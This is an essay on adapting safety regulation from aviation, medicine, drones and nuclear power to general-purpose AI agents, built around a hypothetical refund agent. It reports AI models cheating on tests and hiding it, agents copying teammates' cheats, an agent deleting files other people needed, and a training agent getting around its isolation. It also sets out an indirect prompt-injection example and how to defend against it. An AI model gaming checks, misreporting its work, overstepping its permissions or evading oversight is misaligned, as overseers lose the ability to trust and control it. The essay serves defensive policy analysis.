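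It is harder to standardise how much evidence is enough. At the top integrity level of IEC 61508, a safety function that operates on demand should fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* reported in 2022 that trained models for common classification tasks typically got between one in 10 and one in 1,000 cases wrong. Even the lowest of these error rates was at least ten times too high. Newer models may do better, but no common list of development techniques can guarantee that a particular model will meet the target. A standard could instead require developers to measure each model's performance and add independent protection where it falls short.

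Suppose a supplier sells the same camera system for detecting people to makers of trains, ships and factory robots. A common standard could require one set of evidence showing where the training images came from, who checked the labels, how the supplier kept the test data separate, and when the system fails. This would save the supplier work and give the three manufacturers information they might not otherwise get. But the train may need to detect a person more than a kilometre away, while the factory robot may only need to detect someone within a few metres. If the camera fails, the robot can usually stop at once, but a ship may have to keep moving to avoid a collision.

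A shared core with separate requirements for each sector therefore seems more feasible than a single complete standard. IEC 61508 already works partly this way, since the car industry adapted it into ISO 26262, although aviation kept its own standards. The main risk is that the core becomes too vague because it has to suit every sector. SCSC deliberately uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" in places, and expects users to justify how they interpret them. A regulator without enough specialists to challenge an applicant's weak interpretation may have to accept it.

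## Which of these requirements could be applied to general-purpose AI agents?

General-purpose AI agents plan and carry out many kinds of task. Most consist of a language model connected to software tools that let it read files, send messages or spend money. None of the five sectors wrote its rules for such agents, but companies could adapt many of the requirements for them.

Suppose an online retailer uses an agent to handle 10,000 refund requests a day, and the average refund is £25. The agent reads each customer's email, looks up the order, decides whether to pay, instructs the payment system and writes a reply. The retailer connected the agent to its tools, but another company supplies the language model.

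| Requirement in the sectors | Version for the refund agent | Can ordinary software enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | The agent may read the customer's orders, reply to the customer and refund the original card, up to £100 without approval | Yes |
| Fallback state | The agent stops and hands the case to an employee | Yes, if the case breaks a limit; no, if the agent fails to notice a doubtful claim |
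| Independent safety monitor | A separate program checks each refund against the order | Yes |
| Human who can intervene | An employee approves larger refunds and can halt all payments | Yes |
| Control over changes | A new version of the model must pass set tests before it handles real requests | Yes, while the supplier keeps the old version available |
| Records | The tools log every action, the data behind it and the model version | Yes |

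Singapore's government gave similar advice in a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026. The framework recommends limiting an agent's access to tools and data, and choosing points at which a person must approve what the agent does.

### Limits enforced outside the model

The easiest way to set a limit is to write it into the agent's instructions, but models do not reliably follow them. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Warnings against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning. These percentages may not carry over to handling refunds, which is very different from a hacking exercise, but an instruction that a model breaks about one time in 12 is a poor safeguard for a payment system.

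The retailer can set firmer limits in the payment system itself. A small conventional program could check each refund and pay it only if the order exists, the amount is no more than the customer paid (less any earlier refunds), and the money goes back to the original card. These rules are as precise as the depot vehicle's "closer than 40 metres", so engineers can trace them to code and test them. Only this program should have the password for the payment system, because an agent with the password could bypass the checks.

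Spending caps are harder to set. Refunds normally total £250,000 a day, so a daily cap has to be higher, perhaps £300,000. On an ordinary day, a fault could then waste £50,000 before payments reached the cap. If requests arrive evenly, an hourly cap of £12,500 would stop the same fault after about £2,000 in extra payments. Neither cap would catch wrong refunds that replaced correct ones, because the total would be normal.

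The gate also can't verify that a kettle arrived broken, so the retailer has to rely on the model's judgement, but it can compare the agent's error rate with that of its employees. People misjudge such claims fairly often, so a few thousand carefully checked cases could show whether the agent is much worse.

The tools an agent uses should write the logs, because the agent's own account of its work may be wrong. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Researchers could not find every case by reading the models' written reasoning.

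### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the retailer runs 3,000 test requests and the agent attempts no unauthorised action. By the rule of three, the true rate of attempts could be as high as 0.1%, or 10 a day if the agent handles 10,000 tasks daily. To lower that limit to one a day, the retailer would need 30,000 tests with no unauthorised attempts. Lowering it to one a year would take about 11 million.

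The gate makes the task easier. If it lets through no more than one in 1,000 of the forbidden payments the agent attempts, and the agent and gate fail independently, a forbidden payment will get through at most about once every 100 days. Agents are also much cheaper to test than drones, since a company can run thousands of simulated requests overnight.

Near-duplicate emails add little evidence, as with the runway images. If the 3,000 emails come from only 60 templates, a test with no failures may show only that the failure rate is below about 5%. Test evidence is also weaker because models may detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so the retailer should also check a sample of real cases.

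### When the user sets the task

A runway detector does one task, and its makers can list the conditions in which it should work. The refund agent must handle whatever customers write. One email may ask for a refund, a replacement sent to the customer's sister and advice on removing limescale. The retailer can't list every possible request, so it can't define an ODD by subject.

The company can instead define the limits by which actions the agent can take. The agent may discuss anything, as long as it can only read the customer's orders, reply and request a refund. This works for a refund agent, but an office assistant is useful largely because it has many tools, and some tools are dangerous only in combination. An agent that can read customer records and email any address could leak the records, even if each permission looks harmless alone. With 20 tools, the company would have to consider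 190 pairs, as well as larger combinations.

SORA's operation-by-operation approach offers a partial solution. A company could give an agent the tools for one job at a time. While summarising customer complaints, for example, the agent could read the records but not send email outside the company. Somebody would still have to decide which job a request belongs to, and if the agent decided, it would in effect be choosing its own limits.

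### Instructions hidden in the data

A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text. A customer's email might contain a fake instruction from the retailer's head office to issue a large refund. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

The sector rules deal mostly with faults and accidents rather than deliberate attacks. An attacker can search for an agent's weaknesses by trying many wordings, then keep using one that works. Even if the agent resists 9,999 wordings in 10,000, the one that works may be enough for an attack. The 3/n bound doesn't cover such attacks because it applies only when the tests resemble normal use.

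The security company Gray Swan tests for this weakness and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3% success rate over 15 attempts, while Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant.

One defence is to separate reading from acting. A model could read the email and fill in a short form with the order number, the item and the reason for the refund. Ordinary software would check the form, and a second component that never sees the email would decide what to do. A customer could still lie about the kettle, as they could to a human clerk, but could not easily get the agent to send out other people's records. But unusual requests wouldn't fit the form, so employees would have to handle more of them.

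The retailer could also use a classifier, a program that flags suspicious text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that classifiers and user monitoring may help companies that set up their own AI systems. Because a classifier will miss some attacks, the retailer still needs the gate to limit the loss.

### When the supplier changes the model

A new version of a model can be safer or more dangerous than the last. Faisal reports that in Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and the later Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models, although the institute had switched off some of the new model's safeguards to see what it would attempt.

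The retailer therefore needs a contract that lets it stay on a fixed version of the model and gives it notice of changes. It could then write a change control plan like those used in medicine. The plan might require a new model to attempt nothing unauthorised in 3,000 tests, to judge 2,000 past claims about as accurately as the old one, and to withstand the same set of attacks. The new model might then handle 1% of real requests for a week, or about 700 cases, before taking over the rest.

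Because the gate stays the same, most of the evidence about it still applies to the new version, as with the safety monitors that ASTM describes for drones. The arrangement is weakest when the supplier retires the old version and the new one has failed the tests. The retailer would then have to find another supplier or return the work to its employees, so it should keep enough trained staff to take the work back.

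### Actions that nobody can undo

Stopping is a good fallback only if the harm has not yet happened. The retailer may be able to recover a mistaken payment, but it can't recall an email containing another customer's address. Faisal describes a test in which Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage, and the agent deleted a file that another team was still using.

Such failures also happen outside tests, though nobody knows how often. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. It classes 622 as destructive actions and rates 121 as irreversible or critical. A language model classified the incidents, nobody has verified the reports, and there is no count of the tasks that went well.

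The retailer can make many actions reversible by adding a delay. It could hold each refund for a day, so that it has time to notice 300 claims with the same wording. It could keep deleted records in an archive for a month. For actions that remain irreversible, it could limit the agent's access, for example to one customer's records at a time.

Human approval is another option, but only for a small share of cases. If 2% of requests need approval and each takes three minutes, staff would spend 10 hours a day on approvals. At 20% they would spend 100 hours, and the retailer would be tempted to hurry them. Approvers who almost never see a bad refund may also stop looking carefully. The retailer could measure this by inserting refunds it knows are wrong and counting how many the approvers reject.

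Stopping halfway can also cause harm. If the agent cancels a replacement kettle and then halts before paying the refund, the customer gets neither. The software around the agent should either complete all the linked steps or reverse them.

### Agents that see each other's work

A retailer with 10,000 requests a day would probably run many copies of the agent at once. If the copies share notes about past cases, testing one alone may be misleading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. The agents worked on tasks with automated checks and could see their teammates' submissions.

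Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the checks had accepted the teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

In the refund example, one copy of the agent might discover that marking every doubtful claim as "damaged in transit" closes cases faster, and other copies might learn to do the same from the shared notes. The retailer could keep the copies separate, which would also stop them sharing useful lessons, or have somebody review the notes before other copies can read them. It should also test the agents in groups, because testing them singly can miss problems they cause together, as happened when several driverless taxis blocked a street. In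 the refund example, the behaviour of each agent can also change.

### What AI companies have adopted

OpenAI has started to borrow directly from the older industries. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

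*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument for such a case: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system would not cause one even though it could, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. For the refund agent, where the stakes are much lower, the argument from outside controls is the easiest to support because it depends on the gate. An argument that the model can be trusted with the payment password would rely almost entirely on test results.

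A supplier's safety case for training would not cover the retailer's use of the model, so it would not show that the refund agent is safe. It could still help the retailer if it listed the supplier's tests and its assumptions about how customers would use the model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous actions and monitoring what it does. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before public release, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). This resembles the staged release of drones, with two differences. Isolation is strictest during research, and after release OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on classifiers. A retailer that buys access to the model therefore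 has to set most of the limits on its own tools and data.

OpenAI has also built a central system that can halt any of its research work. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between the decision to stop a job and the end of the model's output. The system halts the job from outside the researcher's program. If Control Room fails, the default is to refuse the models' requests to continue, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Railway brakes that come on when the control signal is lost use the same principle.

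At the refund agent's pace, 35 seconds is about four requests, but noticing a problem and deciding to stop can take much longer. In September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the work for another two and a half hours. The refund agent would handle about 1,000 requests in those two and a half hours. A regulator should therefore ask how long the whole process takes, from the first wrong action to the halt, and who has the authority to order the halt.

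Control Room covers research, and OpenAI has separate arrangements for shutting down its services to customers. The retailer would need its own off switch, which could be as simple as setting the gate to refuse every payment.

The laboratories' own rules focus mainly on much larger harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what the company calls systemic risks. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. If the refund agent paid every claim wrongly for a year, the loss would be about £91 million. Laboratories reasonably put catastrophes first, but this leaves ordinary losses and leaks largely to the companies that use their models.

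OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting companies, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. Under this proposal, the supplier would be responsible for the security of the model, and the retailer for the security of its payment system and customer records.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct instead describes how its models should behave. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail a task rather than get around the rules to complete it. The refund agent would therefore hand over any claim it could not settle within the rules. This is a sensible fallback, but Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Even a model trained on it could sometimes break the rules, so the code could not replace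 limits in the payment system.

### Independent test results

Gray Swan's tracker gives buyers some evidence that does not come from the developer. Its cheating test has put 20 models through 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, while Faisal reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large help a retailer choose a model, but they do not predict how often the refund agent would cheat, because the scenarios are not a sample of refund requests.

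Smaller differences are less informative. Claude Opus 5.5's measured rate was 4.1%, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may not be much better than Gemini 4 Neon. A low cheating rate also doesn't guarantee protection against hidden instructions, since the Gemini models did comparatively well on the hidden-instructions test and less well on cheating.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, according to Faisal, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Ship classification societies are in a similar position when they help develop a design and later assess it.

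Testers also have no common way of counting cheating. Kouremetis notes that NIST, the US standards institute, found cheating in 0.3% of the logs it examined from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. In his own tests, 37.1% of the successful attempts under the ordinary instructions involved cheating. Because the two figures have different denominators, they don't show how much of the gap comes from differences between the models and how much from differences in auditing. To set a maximum cheating rate, a regulator would first have to define cheating and specify how testers should look for it.

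## Who should regulate AI agents that belong to no single sector?

A drone operator knows which regulator to ask for permission. The retailer with the refund agent must obey consumer and data protection law, but it has no regulator to ask. Other agents fall under several regulators at once. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to order building repairs, reschedule clinics around them and adjust the ventilation, including in the operating theatres. One night it switches off a theatre's ventilation for a filter change, relying on a calendar that doesn't show an emergency operation. The mistake involves building equipment, staff safety and patient care, and no single regulator oversees all three.

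### The EU's general law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many that keep regulated products safe. Its annex has two lists of product laws. Makers of products covered by the first list must meet the Act's own requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. For products covered by the second, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new rules under the sector's existing law. Aviation law is on the second list, which is why EASA is preparing AI rules for aviation.

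| Part of the Act | Examples | How the duties apply | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list of product laws | Medical devices, lifts, toys | Directly, if the product already needs a third-party assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Second list of product laws | Aircraft, trains, cars, ship equipment | Through new rules in each sector | When each sector changes its rules |
| List of sensitive uses | Recruitment, credit scoring, marking exams | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
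| General-purpose models | Large language models | Separate duties on the model's developer | August 2025 |

The two later dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for sensitive uses by 16 months and those for products by a year. The delay gives companies more time to prepare and standards bodies more time to finish the technical standards that would show companies how to comply. But the maker of a bleed detector will have no high-risk duties under the Act until August 2028, although medical device law still applies.

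Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The developer of a model that poses "systemic risk" must also test it (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

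These duties don't apply to the refund agent's payment system, because refunds are not on the list of sensitive uses and the agent is not part of a listed product. The model's supplier has to document the model, but nobody has to show that the retailer's gate works.

The hospital's agent is a harder case. Its maker might sell it as an office assistant and exclude high-risk uses in the instructions. If the hospital then used it for a high-risk purpose, the hospital could take on the maker's duties under the Act. This stops companies from avoiding the rules by calling everything an assistant, but it gives those duties to an organisation that knows little about how the model was built.

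### Britain's existing regulators

Britain leaves AI to the regulators it already has. Ministers wrote to regulators in January 2026 asking for plans for safe AI innovation, and the rail regulator responded with an action plan in May. The advantage is expertise, since someone who understands braking distances is better placed to judge an obstacle detector than a general AI inspector.

But the rail regulator described its role as "not to regulate AI itself", and if every regulator takes that view, nobody examines an agent as a whole. In the hospital, the MHRA would ask whether the agent is a medical device, HSE would consider workplace risks, and the data protection regulator would look at how the agent uses patients' records. Each might be satisfied with its own part, but the ventilation failure came from the connection between the calendar and the building controls, which none of them had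 a clear reason to test.

The general duty that HSE enforces comes closest to filling this gap, because it requires employers to control risks to staff and the public whatever technology they use. But it covers only health and safety, so it would not help with leaked customer records or a year of wrong refunds. The AI Security Institute tests leading models, but it is a research body and can't block their release.

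### The American position

The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, has the National Security Agency decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this scheme authorises mandatory licensing.

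*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described the order as a fundamental change from a hands-off approach. The government has become more interested in testing, but it gained no new power to stop a release. Outsiders can't easily judge the tests. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

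A voluntary safety pact followed on 29 September, after President Trump met the heads of several AI companies, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. An order signed the same day replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. That preference may not last. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, wrote that the president's new task force had to reconcile fiercely divided factions in the Cabinet.

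California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws for developers of the most capable models, but the federal government has tried to limit state regulation. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

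Congress has considered replacing state rules with national ones. A bipartisan draft in June would have overridden some state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which stems from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and its requirements would vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

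Even if it became law, the FRONTIER Act would cover only the handful of companies that develop the most advanced models. The refund agent and the hospital's agent could both run on cheaper models, and the most likely causes of harm are the tools and permissions that the retailer and the hospital chose. The FDA would regulate the hospital's agent only if its function made it a medical device.

### Approval before sale and the Boeing 737 MAX

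Besides writing requirements, sector regulators can draw on approvals, licences, assessors, incident reports and accident investigations. A new regulator for agents would have to decide which of these to copy.

Approval before sale is the strongest form of regulation, because a company has to produce its evidence before it can earn any money. The FAA approves airliner designs this way, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. Delegating makes sense in principle, since no agency could employ an expert on every part of an aircraft.

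The Boeing 737 MAX showed how delegation can fail. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 that killed 346 people. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international review led by a former NTSB chairman found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

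In a 2016 internal survey of employees who checked designs for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Congress changed the system in December 2020, and the FAA now has to approve these employees individually.

An approval agency for AI would be tempted to delegate for the same reason, because developers employ many of the people who understand the models best. It would need enough specialists of its own to rerun important tests, and developers would have to tell it about late changes. It would also have to decide what to approve. The refund agent is fairly safe behind its gate but dangerous if it has the payment password. Approving the model alone would miss this difference, because the model is the same in both cases.

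### Licensed operators and outside assessors

A licence puts continuing duties on the organisation that uses the equipment, but it protects the public only if the regulator is prepared to act against the licensee. Britain licenses the companies that run nuclear sites, and Japan had a similar system when a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011. The plant's operator had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could be far higher than the plant's defences, but the company had not strengthened them. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the accident on collusion between the company, its regulators and the government.

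A government could require a licence according to what an agent can do, much as SORA requires more evidence for riskier flights. Licensing every business that uses an agent would be impractical, since there might be millions. A hospital might need a licence to operate an agent that can switch off ventilation in an operating theatre, but not one that only drafts replies to customers. For the first agent, the hospital would have to show that it had competent staff, controlled the agent's permissions and could shut it down.

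Third-party assessors could do some of the checking. In the EU, assessors called notified bodies check medical devices, and the manufacturer pays them. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone for years while a German notified body certified its quality system. The company hid the silicone from auditors, who gave notice of their visits. EU law now requires unannounced audits.

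Surprise checks would be even more useful for agents, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. An assessor could insert false refund claims among the retailer's real ones without telling its staff. Assessors would also need a common definition of cheating, or companies could choose whichever assessor found the least cheating. Companies would have less influence over the results if the regulator assigned the assessors and collected their fees from the companies.

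### Incident reports and accident investigators

Compulsory reports can reveal a pattern that no single company would notice. If 200 retailers use the same model and each sees one strange refund a month, each may dismiss it as a fluke. A regulator that received all 200 reports could look for a common cause.

People have to file the reports, and somebody has to read them. In medicine, most errors by AI devices probably go unreported. Aviation regulators have much better data but have sometimes failed to use them. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near a Washington airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB found records of more than 15,000 close encounters between commercial aircraft and helicopters at that airport in just over three years.

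For agents, useful reports would include near misses, such as a forbidden payment that the gate blocked. They would also need to state the model version and how many tasks the agent had done, so that a regulator could calculate a rate. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and incident reporting protocols. It would be hard to set a reporting threshold low enough to include ordinary harm but not so low that trivial reports overwhelmed the regulator.

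Accident investigators work best when they are independent of the regulator, because they may have to criticise it. For example, the NTSB asked Arizona to change its approach after the Uber crash. But the NTSB can only make recommendations. In 2017 it asked six car makers to limit their driver assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. More than two years later, Tesla was the only one that had not replied.

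An investigator of agent accidents would need legal power to obtain the logs, the permissions and the exact version of the model, even if the supplier had withdrawn that version. The investigator could run the hospital's agent on the same calendar 1,000 times and count how often it switched off the ventilation, whereas aviation investigators cannot repeat a crash with the same aircraft.

AI companies have begun to investigate their own failures, and OpenAI includes investigations of misalignment incidents in its guidelines for safety cases. Company investigators probably know the systems better than any outsider would, but they may find it hard to conclude that their own management took too much risk or should have delayed a product.

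Governments could introduce reporting and investigation before they agree on how safe an agent must be, because neither requires a safety threshold. Both would also cover all agents, including those that belong to no single sector. So they seem the best institutions to start with, although they mostly help to prevent repeats of accidents that have already happened.

### Should an agency approve advanced AI?

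In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to the US Senate that an agency license the most capable models. More recently, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, proposed regulation modelled on the FAA. He compares advanced models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or use them badly.

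Qualified third parties would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, or make the developer withdraw it. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

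Amodei did not always want this. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first. He thinks the evidence changed when Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, showed how dangerous AI could be to computer security. His account supports compulsory cyber tests more strongly than compulsory tests for biological and autonomy risks, which he expects to become serious later.

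Critics object that approval would take too long. Amodei himself notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he wants the FDA to move faster. If a developer releases a model every three months, even a one-year review would end with four newer models ready. Delay can also make users less safe. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Opus 5 in Gray Swan's tests, so holding it back would have left customers with the model that cheated more.

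Supporters can answer that an agency need not copy drug trials. Testers can run thousands of trials on a model in a day, while a drug company may wait years to see whether patients get better. A legal deadline and something like the FDA's change control plans could keep reviews short. This answer is good for small updates but weaker for a model with new abilities, because testers may first have to invent the tests.

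Another objection is that the industry would capture the agency. When Anthropic published its proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The proposal could be right whatever the company's motive, but the concern is reasonable because large developers can afford compliance departments and small ones often can't. A threshold based on computing power would exempt most small companies, at least at first. It would need regular revision because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

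Capture could also happen after the agency opened. Specialists would move between it and the companies, and private testers might win business by being lenient. Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism and would allow models to be blocked only because of his four risks. These limits would make it harder for a government to punish a company it disliked, but they would do less to stop the agency from depending on developers for its information, which was the FAA's problem with the 737 MAX.

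The lack of agreed standards may be the most serious objection to an agency. An aviation regulator can compare a new wing with decades of tests, but researchers still disagree about how to count cheating by an AI model. Official approval based on weak tests could make things worse by giving customers false confidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should have verifiable evidence for high-stakes AI outputs rather than having to accept them on faith. Supporters of an agency could make the same argument, because developers have little reason to produce comparable evidence until somebody requires it. An agency could begin by blocking only models that clearly fail, without describing the others as safe.

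Some models would also be hard to control after release. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. The agency would therefore have to get the decision right before a downloadable model is released.

An approval agency therefore makes most sense for the few models that could help somebody cause a catastrophe. It would do little about the refund agent or the hospital's ventilation. A general duty on the organisation that deploys the agent would suit those cases better. It would be similar to Britain's workplace duty but would also cover financial loss and privacy.

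### Limits that the laboratories set themselves

In late November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree among themselves to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

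The suggested measure is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 2.3 for the first model and 1.6 for the second. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) recommends perplexity as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures even though they help its competitors.

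Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own figures in return and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but thinks that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete system of limits would need to mitigate them. He notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A company might therefore stay within a limit on loss while making its models more capable through reinforcement learning.

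That would repeat a familiar problem with prescriptive rules, where a company can obey the rule and still create the danger. A combination of measures would be harder to evade, and Pachocki's proposal allows for measures other than loss. Even so, a capability limit differs from most rules in the older sectors. Drone regulators restrict where a drone may fly and whom it could hurt, not how capable its software may be. That approach is hard to apply to a model that might escape from its developer's computers, so a capability limit may be justified there even if the measure is crude.

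The proposal also lacks most of what a regulation needs. Constantin points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A checker would need access to companies' unreleased models. It would also need a private collection of text to test them on, because a developer could lower its model's perplexity on any public collection by training on it.
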